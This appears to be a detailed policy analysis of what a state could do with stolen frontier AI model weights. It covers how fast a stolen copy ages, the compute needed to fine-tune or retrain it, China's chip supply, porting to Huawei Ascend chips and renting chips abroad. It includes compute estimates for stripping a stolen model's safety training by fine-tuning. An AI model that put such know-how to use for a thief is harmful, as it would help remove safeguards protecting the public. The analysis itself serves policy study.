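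American defenders could also use their larger stock of chips to find flaws first, but this protects a system only once the fix is installed. Lohn explains that although AI can help write a fix, installing it takes longer, because some systems cannot easily restart and a faulty update can crash others. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and break into systems whose owners have not yet installed it, and AI lets them do this faster. Some maintainers of widely used software have stopped paying for reports of flaws because they receive too many. Breunig's comparison also has to hold for each system separately, since an attacker can concentrate on one network while defenders divide their effort among many.

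Lohn himself gives the best argument that quantity matters. Security teams layer defences without expecting any single one to hold, and he thinks this approach fails against an AI system that keeps probing for gaps. Chinese attackers have already used Anthropic's models this way, making many attempts with ordinary tools. However, every failed attempt on a network with active defenders risks raising an alarm, and AISI's simulations did not test that. In April 2026, Lohn judged that the danger of AI greatly increasing the number of China's targets was still "more hypothetical than realized".

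## What it takes to build a successor from a stolen model

A state that steals a model can use it as it is, but the copy will go out of date as the developer trains better ones. Whether the theft gives the state a lasting position depends on what it can build from the copy, and building a successor takes far more chips than running the stolen model.

### How fast a frozen copy ages

Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one index, and the best score on it has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, if a state stole the best model and never improved it, the copy would be about 7 points behind the frontier after six months and 14 or 15 points behind after a year.

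The more useful comparison is with what the state could have had without stealing. By Lohn's estimate the best Chinese models are about half a year behind the American ones, which is also about 7 points. If they stay that far behind, the copy loses its lead over them like this:

| Time since the theft | Stolen copy against the frontier | Stolen copy against the best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| At once | level | 7 points ahead |
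| 3 months | 4 points behind | 4 points ahead |
| 6 months | 7 points behind | level |
| 12 months | 14 to 15 points behind | 7 points behind |

A stolen model stays ahead of domestic models for as long as domestic developers lag the frontier, however fast the frontier advances. With the four-month gap that Epoch AI found for published models, the lead would last four months. A state that always wanted a better model than its own developers could make would have to steal a new one two or three times a year. Stealing a model before its release would add some months to the lead, minus the weeks it takes to get an unfamiliar model running well.

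Banerjee expects labs to tighten their security after a theft, which could leave the attacker with only one chance to steal a model. He would not be surprised, though, if the attacker had many chances.

Ageing also matters more for some uses of a stolen model than for others. A copy that could sort intercepted documents last year can still do so this year, but it falls behind in contests, such as attacking networks whose defenders have newer models or competing for customers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that a company could hardly keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI expects anything the frontier models can do to be widely available in less than a year, partly because good open models now run on a personal computer.

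### Fine-tuning

The cheapest way to change a stolen model is to fine-tune it on a small set of chosen examples. By the rule of thumb for training, teaching DeepSeek's V3 from another billion tokens (about 750 million words) takes

6 × 37 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations,

or about 180 chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved in pre-training.

Memory is the harder limit. For each weight, the chips have to hold the weight itself, the latest correction to it, and usually two running averages of past corrections. At two to four bytes per number, training all of V3's weights takes 5 to 11 terabytes, the memory of about 70 to 135 H100s. Methods that freeze the original weights and train a small add-on need much less.

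Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, which Banerjee expects a thief to want, and can teach the model specialised material that its developer never had. It improves general ability much less, so it would not stop the copy from becoming outdated.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's general ability, and OpenAI's recent models suggest how much it can add to a single pre-trained model. OpenAI used to increase its training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI counts GPT-5 as an exception. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) agrees with Kourabi and Patel that OpenAI probably built GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on GPT-4o's pre-training, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. If the guess is right, a state that had stolen GPT-4o could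 in principle have kept building successors on it for a year and a half without any new pre-training. This is the best evidence that stealing a model could bring lasting benefits.

The compute used to turn a pre-trained model into a reasoning model has risen steeply. DeepSeek spent 147,000 chip-hours turning V3 into R1, or about $294,000 at $2 an hour. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute of the underlying models, a range that reflects how little was known. xAI says the extra training for Grok 4 took about as much compute as pre-training. If that was half of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for the whole model, it comes to about 200 million chip-hours at DeepSeek's pre-training speed, or about 1,400 times as many as R1 took.

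The true number may be even higher, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 5 to 20% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pre-training.

A thief with few questions to ask would probably do better to let the stolen model think longer than to give it more reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it think 100 times longer. Starting from R1's 147,000 chip-hours, that much training would take about 1.5 billion chip-hours. A 100,000-token answer from a model of V3's design takes about eight minutes of H100 time, so the same chip-hours could instead produce about ten billion such answers.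 Epoch AI doubts Ord's estimate, but even if it were a hundred times too high, longer thinking would still be the better choice for any weapons laboratory. More training makes sense for a state that wants to use the model on a national scale, or that wants abilities longer thinking cannot reach.

Besides compute, the developer needs a large stock of training tasks and automatic ways of scoring attempts at them, neither of which comes with the weights. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has already stolen many of the methods.

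### Writing the data for a new model

One suspected cause of the stall in pre-training was a shortage of good text. Ord cites court documents in which Meta's staff called a pirated library of books essential to matching the best models, although the indexed web held about 30 times as much unused text as GPT-4-level training had taken. He proposed making up the shortage with a strong model, which could write many computer programs and mathematical proofs. A checker could discard the wrong ones, and the rest would go into the next model's training data. For essays, which no checker can verify, the model could revise its drafts several times and keep only the best. It could also grade existing documents so the developer could drop the worst.

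A thief could do all of this with a stolen model and would then have a next model of its own. Producing the data would take a moderate number of chips. At 100 to 1,000 tokens per second per chip, the range that published tests support, writing a tenth of V3's training text (about 1.5 trillion tokens) would take between 400,000 and 4 million chip-hours, assuming the thief keeps every page. Reading and grading the full 14.8 trillion tokens would take about a million chip-hours, though a smaller model could do much of the grading.

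The thief still has to do a new pre-training run, and theft doesn't reduce the number of operations it requires. A run of V3's size takes 2.66 million chip-hours, which many Chinese companies could afford. A frontier run is much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges multiply to 86 million chip-hours, and the high ends to nearly 400 million.

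### Amplifying and distilling

Ord's more ambitious idea is to repeat the cycle many times, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program started with a neural network that had random weights and estimated, for a given board position, which moves were good and who would win. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, running the network thousands of times before every move to search through possible continuations. With this search, it played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the eventual winners, and the improved network guided a better search in the next round.

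Ord calls the first half of a round amplification and the second half distillation. In a three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games, or about 196 rounds, and then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to none. After a separate 40-day run, the program's Elo rating, a measure of skill based on game results, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

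In a language model, long thinking replaces the search and uses almost all the compute. If one round covers a million problems, with ten attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, the model generates a trillion tokens. An H100 running a model like V3 generates about 200 tokens per second during long reasoning, so this takes about 1.4 million chip-hours. Training on the million best answers, at 1,000 tokens each, would take another 180 chip-hours.

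Ord wrote that the method might fail for language models because it could level off quickly, need ever larger models to absorb what the thinking produces, or take too many rounds. It might also work only in fields like mathematics and programming, where a checker can verify answers. Even if it works, a thief would have to run every round beyond those the developer had already completed.

The table shows how long each step would take on 10,000 chips as fast as the H100. Fine-tuning would take negligible time, but the steps a state would need to keep up with the frontier would take years.

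| Step | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 180 | 1 minute |
| Reinforcement learning, R1 | 147,000 | 15 hours |
| Writing 1.5 trillion tokens of training text | 0.4 to 4 million | 2 to 17 days |
| One round of amplification, as above | 1.4 million | 6 days |
| Pre-training, GPT-4.5 | 86 to 400 million | 1 to 4.5 years |
| Reinforcement learning, Grok 4 | about 200 million | 2.3 years |

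### Experiments

These figures leave out the largest expense, which is the work before a new model's final training run. A developer tries ideas at small scale, tests the promising ones at larger scale, and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu put the share of the final runs at 9.6%, so OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other work for each dollar it spent on the final runs of released models.

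They then made the same calculation for two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research compute and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. All three shares are rough. OpenAI's depends on projections it showed investors in September 2024, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, whose cost Denain and Wu had to guess. The figures also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

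A thief who copies a finished model avoids repeating the experiments behind it, but building a successor takes new ones. If the thief used the same share of its compute for the final run as OpenAI, an 80-million-chip-hour final run would come with a research programme of about 830 million chip-hours in total. At MiniMax's share, the total would be about 350 million. Stolen methods might reduce this total more than stolen weights would. Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute for final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are weak evidence either way.

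Leading AI developers' compute budgets are also growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A thief that kept the same number of chips would run a shrinking share of the world's experiments.

### Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips

The remaining way to extend a stolen model is to use copies of it as researchers, who would find better methods and so get more out of each chip. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates that 1,000 times more talent would speed up progress only 25 times. The estimate assumes that a company gets 30 times as many researchers, each as good as its best human and working 30 times as fast, with no additional chips.

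Speed comes first in their calculation. Someone who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would progress at 40% of their usual pace, and extended this to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, because extra staff can design experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early, and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so they cut the result by a factor that averages about a half:

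7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26.

Their 90% interval runs from 8 to 139. A separate survey of five people who had worked at frontier labs led them to an estimate of 24, and a third method gave 417, which they set aside as too high. The inputs rest on little evidence. They got the 40% figure by lowering the 60% that six AI safety researchers gave in a poll, and the factor of 2.5 comes from eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

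Scarce compute might limit research less than the group thinks. *When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts' critique of the group's forecasts, shows how AI researchers could in principle speed research up 2,500 times on limited compute. They would choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Second Thoughts calls any one of these steps a remarkable achievement. A thief short of chips would gain most from running experiments on less compute, but the developer could do the same with its larger stock of chips.

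A thief would need relatively little compute to run the automated researchers. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, a leading company in 2027 runs 200,000 of them on 5% of its ten million H100-equivalents. If the 40% rule also holds for AI researchers, a state that stole a rival's model and had a tenth of its chips would make progress at 40% of the rival's pace. This is a significant handicap, but much smaller than the tenfold gap in chips.

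### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, describes what could happen after a theft. Its leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, keeps its best models to itself and uses them to speed up its own research. China, with about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, merges its research under one company, DeepCent, and sends most of its new chips to a single site. According to the scenario's official summary, that site holds millions of chips.

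Chinese leaders must decide when to steal a model, because they expect OpenBrain to detect a theft and improve its security. If they steal Agent-1, OpenBrain's 2026 model, their research might go nearly 50% faster. If they wait, they might get a better model or might no longer be able to steal one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace at which OpenBrain finds better methods.

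In the AI 2027 scenario, the stolen copy of Agent-2 is outdated almost immediately. In March OpenBrain uses thousands of its own Agent-2 copies to build Agent-3, which codes better than any human. Copies in three large data centres write training data while two more data centres update the weights, much as in Ord's loop. By June OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 Agent-3 copies and 25% for the experiments they design, and it finds better methods ten times as fast as humans alone would.

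DeepCent spends those months getting Agent-2 to run efficiently and then post-training it. In August it has 10% of the world's compute against OpenBrain's 20%, and it moves at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". DeepCent's AI systems speed up research tenfold, and OpenBrain's speed it up 25-fold. China is two months behind and has to train its own models from then on. In two months at 10 to 25 times the human pace, OpenBrain makes as much progress on methods as human researchers would in about 20 to 50 months.

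Compute explains less of DeepCent's disadvantage than the scenario suggests. By the 40% rule in *Takeoff Forecast*, a company with half as much compute should do research at about three-quarters of the pace. Compute may limit research more tightly once labour is abundant, and the rule would miss this because it is based on human researchers. But part of DeepCent's disadvantage must come from using Agent-2 while its rival had Agent-3, and a second theft could have removed that part.

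The scenario also depends on guesses that AI will become able to automate most AI research in 2027, that China will pool nearly all its chips, and that American security will improve enough after February to stop further thefts. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for that automation, though their median forecasts were later. They also thought it very plausible that China would go on to steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and called their choice to have the thefts stop a toss-up.

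The scenario's theft is still in the future, but in February 2026 the AI Futures Project found that the measures it had predicted for 2025 were advancing at about 65% of the forecast speed. Although compute grew mostly on schedule, AI was speeding up research less than predicted. The leading American companies were also within about two months of each other, whereas the scenario had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. A thief would therefore have several targets of nearly equal value.

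By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to 70 to 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update also changed the forecasting model to account for the need to train a model before benefiting from a better method. This means that even a stolen idea takes chips to use. On November 10 the AI Futures Project announced in the title of another update that the intelligence explosion, its term for AI rapidly improving AI, looked likely to happen in 2027 after all.

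If the group is right, a stolen model would fall behind much faster than the index suggests. OpenBrain's overall progress in June 2027 is limited to about five times the normal rate because half of normal progress comes from adding compute, which AI does not speed up. At that rate, the frontier would rise by about 6 points a month on the index, and a frozen copy would fall as far behind in five weeks as it does in half a year today. DeepCent could keep up by theft only if it stole a model nearly every month.

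## The chips available inside China

A state that steals a model has to run it on whatever AI chips it can get. China's stock consists mainly of Ascend chips from Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, and Nvidia chips that were imported under licence or smuggled in. Nobody publishes a total, but public estimates for each source add up to roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about as much computing power as Nvidia ships in five weeks.

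### Huawei's output

A 2026 Epoch AI study estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Outsiders can't observe the factories, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the supply of memory. Each Ascend needs a known amount of memory, China has few sources of it, and each kind fits only some of Huawei's chips. The last column splits Epoch AI's total by chip, using its rating of about 0.5 H100s for a 950 and its implied rating of about 0.8 for a 910C.

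| Chip | Where the memory comes from | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

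Huawei's output for the year totals 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output, 5.9 million much faster chips, is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or up to 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

The total is better supported than the breakdown, since the *Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled memory by dividing unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and it calls the estimate highly speculative.

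Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, which would leave about 220,000 H100-equivalents to other Chinese chipmakers. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon, the best known of these, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. Cambricon has to compete with Huawei for Chinese memory.

### Why memory sets the limit

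China can make far more processors than it can supply with memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could support more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They forecast fewer than one million, because Huawei was about to use up its foreign HBM. China had imported 13 million stacks, including seven million that Samsung sent in the month between the announcement of the American memory controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

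Patel and colleagues expected Chinese-made HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. Their overall forecast was too low because they considered slower memory unsuitable for serious use, and Huawei then put it into half of the year's chips.

CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has trouble producing HBM because it has to stack eight thin memory chips without cracking or warping them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35% of the company's HBM survives the first half of manufacturing and 70% of that survives the second, so about a quarter is usable. CXMT also has commercial reasons to prefer ordinary memory, which yields more than three times as many bits from each silicon wafer and earns much higher margins during the current shortage. The company's share prospectus does not mention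 HBM.

At the end of 2025, CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect this to rise to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because they think the government will insist on the increase. Epoch AI based its forecast on these numbers. It assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as rival chip designers take more, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

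Huawei would produce around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM. Nvidia would by then be producing nearly a hundred million, so Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese producers, a trade worth over $40 billion, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Some smuggling of this kind already happens. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese companies buy HBM through foreign offices and partners. Intermediaries also ship it into China in half-assembled modules that do not legally count as finished AI chips. The memory is then removed and mounted on Chinese processors.

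Epoch AI is less pessimistic about Huawei when it measures output by memory bandwidth, the main limit on decode. By that measure, Huawei's output from Chinese-made HBM would grow from 0.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028, or from 1.4% to 3.2% of Nvidia's.

### Nvidia chips under licence

The policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected licensed H200s to make up about 60% of the total and Huawei's Ascends about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends manufactured abroad for Huawei through front companies.

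A B300 equals about 3.4 H100s by the measure in the export rules, so the forecast comes to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, including about 650,000 H200s and Ascends equivalent to about 270,000 H100s. The total may turn out nearly right, but the actual mix of chips has been almost the reverse of the forecast.

By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of 3.4 million requested, according to *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. But Beijing let in very few of the chips. In July, a senior commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’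 despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

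By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld import approval, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the company gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume shipments.

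The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of such sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, enough for about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price CSIS used for the H100. Hardly any H200s had arrived by mid-July, so most of the 600,000 must have come in roughly that quarter. At the same price, all 600,000 would have cost $15 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked many of them as sales, or the two sources overstated the number.

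Whatever the number is, only China's own import policy keeps these chips off the mainland. If the Chinese government wanted to run a stolen model on them, it could let them in immediately. The buyers would break the terms of their American licences, but the United States would have no way to take the chips back.

### Smuggled chips

The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the smuggling. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved $2.5 billion of servers, which would have held at most about 60,000 B300s at Epoch AI's price of $40,000 per chip. That many B300s have the same rated performance as 200,000 H100s.

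Prices in China suggest that smugglers still supply far fewer chips than buyers want. UA.News' *Hong Kong holds 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips for China* reports that at the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market asked more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000, or over $100,000 per chip) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, cost more than 20 million yuan.

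Some Blackwell chips have certainly been useful to Chinese developers. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that point to training on Blackwell hardware. These patterns cannot show whether a developer used smuggled chips in China or rented ones abroad.

### Running models on Ascends

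Huawei's two newest chips, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training, have the same processor but different memory. In late 2026 Huawei could not make enough 950DTs. Demand for it rose so sharply after the November rule on rented chips that some companies that had recently switched to the chip would have to wait until the second half of 2027 for delivery, according to *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

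Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, and every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Nvidia's equivalent system has 72 chips with links about twice as fast. Large systems suit models like DeepSeek's, which spread their experts over many chips and pass huge numbers of tiny messages between them. One CloudMatrix has more than twice the 176 chips that DeepSeek used for one prefill unit and one decode unit of V3. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, that is about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

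Specialists disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA programming system, to be years behind. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

For running models, the evidence from December 2026 favours Shan and Patel. DeepSeek serves its V4.1 Flash model to the public on 950DTs. It reported that each one does about 30 to 40% as much inference work as an Nvidia B200, and Chinese media that compared DeepSeek's figures with Nvidia's placed the chip slightly above the H200. Epoch AI rates a 950DT at half an H200's speed on 8-bit numbers, so measuring the chip in H100-equivalents understates its value for inference by about half.

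The Ascend 950DT's advantage is mainly in decode. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, the chip generates about 6,800 tokens per second with V4.1 Flash, up from 2,469 before the latest round of software improvements. In prefill it handles 26,030 tokens per second, compared with 77,740 for a Blackwell. These are DeepSeek's numbers, for a small model it designed to spread across more Ascends than before. A stolen American model would probably perform worse on Ascends at first.

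### Training models on Ascends

Training at the frontier is harder. Tens of thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks or months, arithmetic speed matters more, and a software fault can ruin the run. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but Epoch AI reports that they could not complete a run. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei has done better with its own models. In May 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascends. The chips reached 30% of their rated speed, near the top of the 15 to 35% range that Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training generally. But the cluster's total rated speed equals that of only a few thousand H100s, while training GPT-4.5 took at least 40,000.

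DeepSeek may soon provide a much better test. The Russian-language article *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) reports that the company plans to pre-train its next large model, V5, on the Ascend 950, after using Chinese chips mostly for inference until now. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre for at least 160,000 950DTs. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. If Ascends trained as efficiently relative to their rated performance as Nvidia's chips do, the cluster could finish a pre-training run of GPT-4.5's size, 86 to 400 million chip-hours, in roughly six weeks to seven months.

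Huawei was still testing its large 950DT systems for training in December 2026 and expected to supply them in volume around the turn of the year. Until V5 or a similar model appears, there is good evidence that Ascend chips can run a frontier model but little evidence that they can train one.

### Moving a stolen model to Ascend

Model weights are not tied to the type of chip that produced them. Patel and colleagues call the idea that a model must run on the hardware it was trained on "entirely false", and note that Anthropic trained Claude 4 on both Nvidia and Google chips and serves it on those and Amazon's. The difficulty in moving a model to another type of chip lies in the software around the weights.

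A thief would first rebuild the model's architecture in a programming framework that supports Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has been making the chips work with common frameworks such as PyTorch and vLLM. A model from a developer that uses Nvidia chips may already be written in PyTorch, and much of that code would carry over. Google's developers generally use a different framework, whose compiler fits the model to Google's own chips, so the thief would have to rewrite more of the code.

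The thief may also have to convert the weights to another number format. The Ascend 910C cannot calculate directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format in which DeepSeek stores V3's weights. Expanding the weights to 16 bits doubles their size, so V3 with some working memory needs 12 of these chips instead of 6. Converting them to 8-bit integers avoids the doubling but may slightly reduce accuracy. Zuo and colleagues used integers when they ran R1 on the 910C. The 950 can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers directly.

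Most of the work goes into kernels, the short programs that perform a model's heaviest operations as fast as the chip allows. Programmers write these almost from scratch for each type of chip. The Ascend software that DeepSeek released on September 30 and December 1 includes kernels for matrix multiplication, for the attention step in which a model looks back over earlier text, for picking the highest-scoring candidates, and for communication between chips that hold different experts. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) also lists components that manage memory and schedule users' requests.

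Anyone, including a thief, may use this code. How much it helps depends on how closely the stolen model resembles DeepSeek's, and leading American developers keep their designs secret. Huawei's 950 chip makes adaptation easier because it can run code in the same style as Nvidia's chips.

Finally, the thief has to check that the ported model works correctly, since faulty software can produce plausible but wrong answers. One way is to run a slow copy of the model on a few Nvidia chips and compare the outputs, and China has enough Nvidia chips to do this.

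A capable state team would not need years to get a stolen model running efficiently on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek was serving its model at large scale on Ascends within months, and its software changes alone nearly tripled the chip's text generation speed. But DeepSeek knew its own model thoroughly and had Huawei's help. A thief would probably face several months of poor efficiency, and in that time the stolen model would lose much of its lead over Chinese models.

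### What the stock could run

| Part of the stock, end of 2026 | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ascends made in 2024 and 2025 | 0.8 million | Patel and colleagues' count of 1.3 million chips |
| Ascends made in 2026 | 0.9 million | Epoch AI |
| Other Chinese chips made in 2026 | 0.2 million | Epoch AI's 80% share for Huawei |
| H200s on the mainland | Tens of thousands | About 10,000 each for several companies |
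| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 0.14 million | CNAS's median, counting each as one H100 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | Up to 0.6 million | Two unnamed people |

Without the Hong Kong chips, this comes to about two million. The figure leaves out chips smuggled since 2024 and chips Nvidia sold to China legally before the 2026 licences, but it includes some Ascends that Huawei will not finish or deliver until 2027. The true total could easily be half a million higher or lower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

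At the rates worked out earlier for models of V3's size and larger, two million H100-equivalents could run 10 to 100 million copies of a stolen model giving short answers, or 2 to 20 million doing long reasoning. However, Chinese companies are already using nearly all of these chips, so a government would have to take them from other uses.

Most of the uses that give a state a motive to steal model weights would take few of the chips in China. A thousand simulated network attacks a month would take 40 to 400 H100s, and one CloudMatrix 384 is rated at about 300. A hundred of these systems, a tenth of what Huawei says it has deployed, would cover the top estimate for running 30,000 AI research agents, though not the agents' experiments. A public chatbot giving 1.2 billion people ten short answers a day would take between 7% and 70% of the national stock. One long piece of reasoning a day for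 each of them would take at least 7 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what China has.

If Huawei adds about a million chips a year, China's stock will probably still be under four million at the end of 2028. That would be enough to run the chatbot even at the high estimate, but not to provide long reasoning for everyone. Output could dip in 2027, because the foreign HBM used in the 910C will be gone. China would also fall further behind in relative terms, with Nvidia producing as much in two weeks of 2028 as China had accumulated in years.

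The outlook for 2030 is much less certain. In a deliberately optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China makes two million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a single year. That would be enough to give every Chinese citizen a long answer a day from a model of V3's size, but not from one ten times as demanding. The calculation relies on the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications. Other estimates also put China's capacity lower, at about 1.4 million wafers a month by then.

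## Renting chips in other countries to run a stolen model

China has about two million H100-equivalents, nearly all of them in use, but Chinese companies also use chips located abroad. A renter in Beijing can send code and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, which runs the computation and sends back the results. No hardware crosses the Chinese border, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. A thief could in principle run a stolen model on these machines from China.

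### US law on remote access

US export law covers goods, software and technical information that someone ships or transmits. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer none of these. Cloud companies had relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026). When the Bureau extended its chip controls in October 2023, it barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not say whether renting counted. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of America's most advanced AI chips, while demand in China fell sharply.

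The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap by letting the Bureau license remote use of chips as it licenses shipments. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a companion bill, but the Senate had not passed the act as of mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

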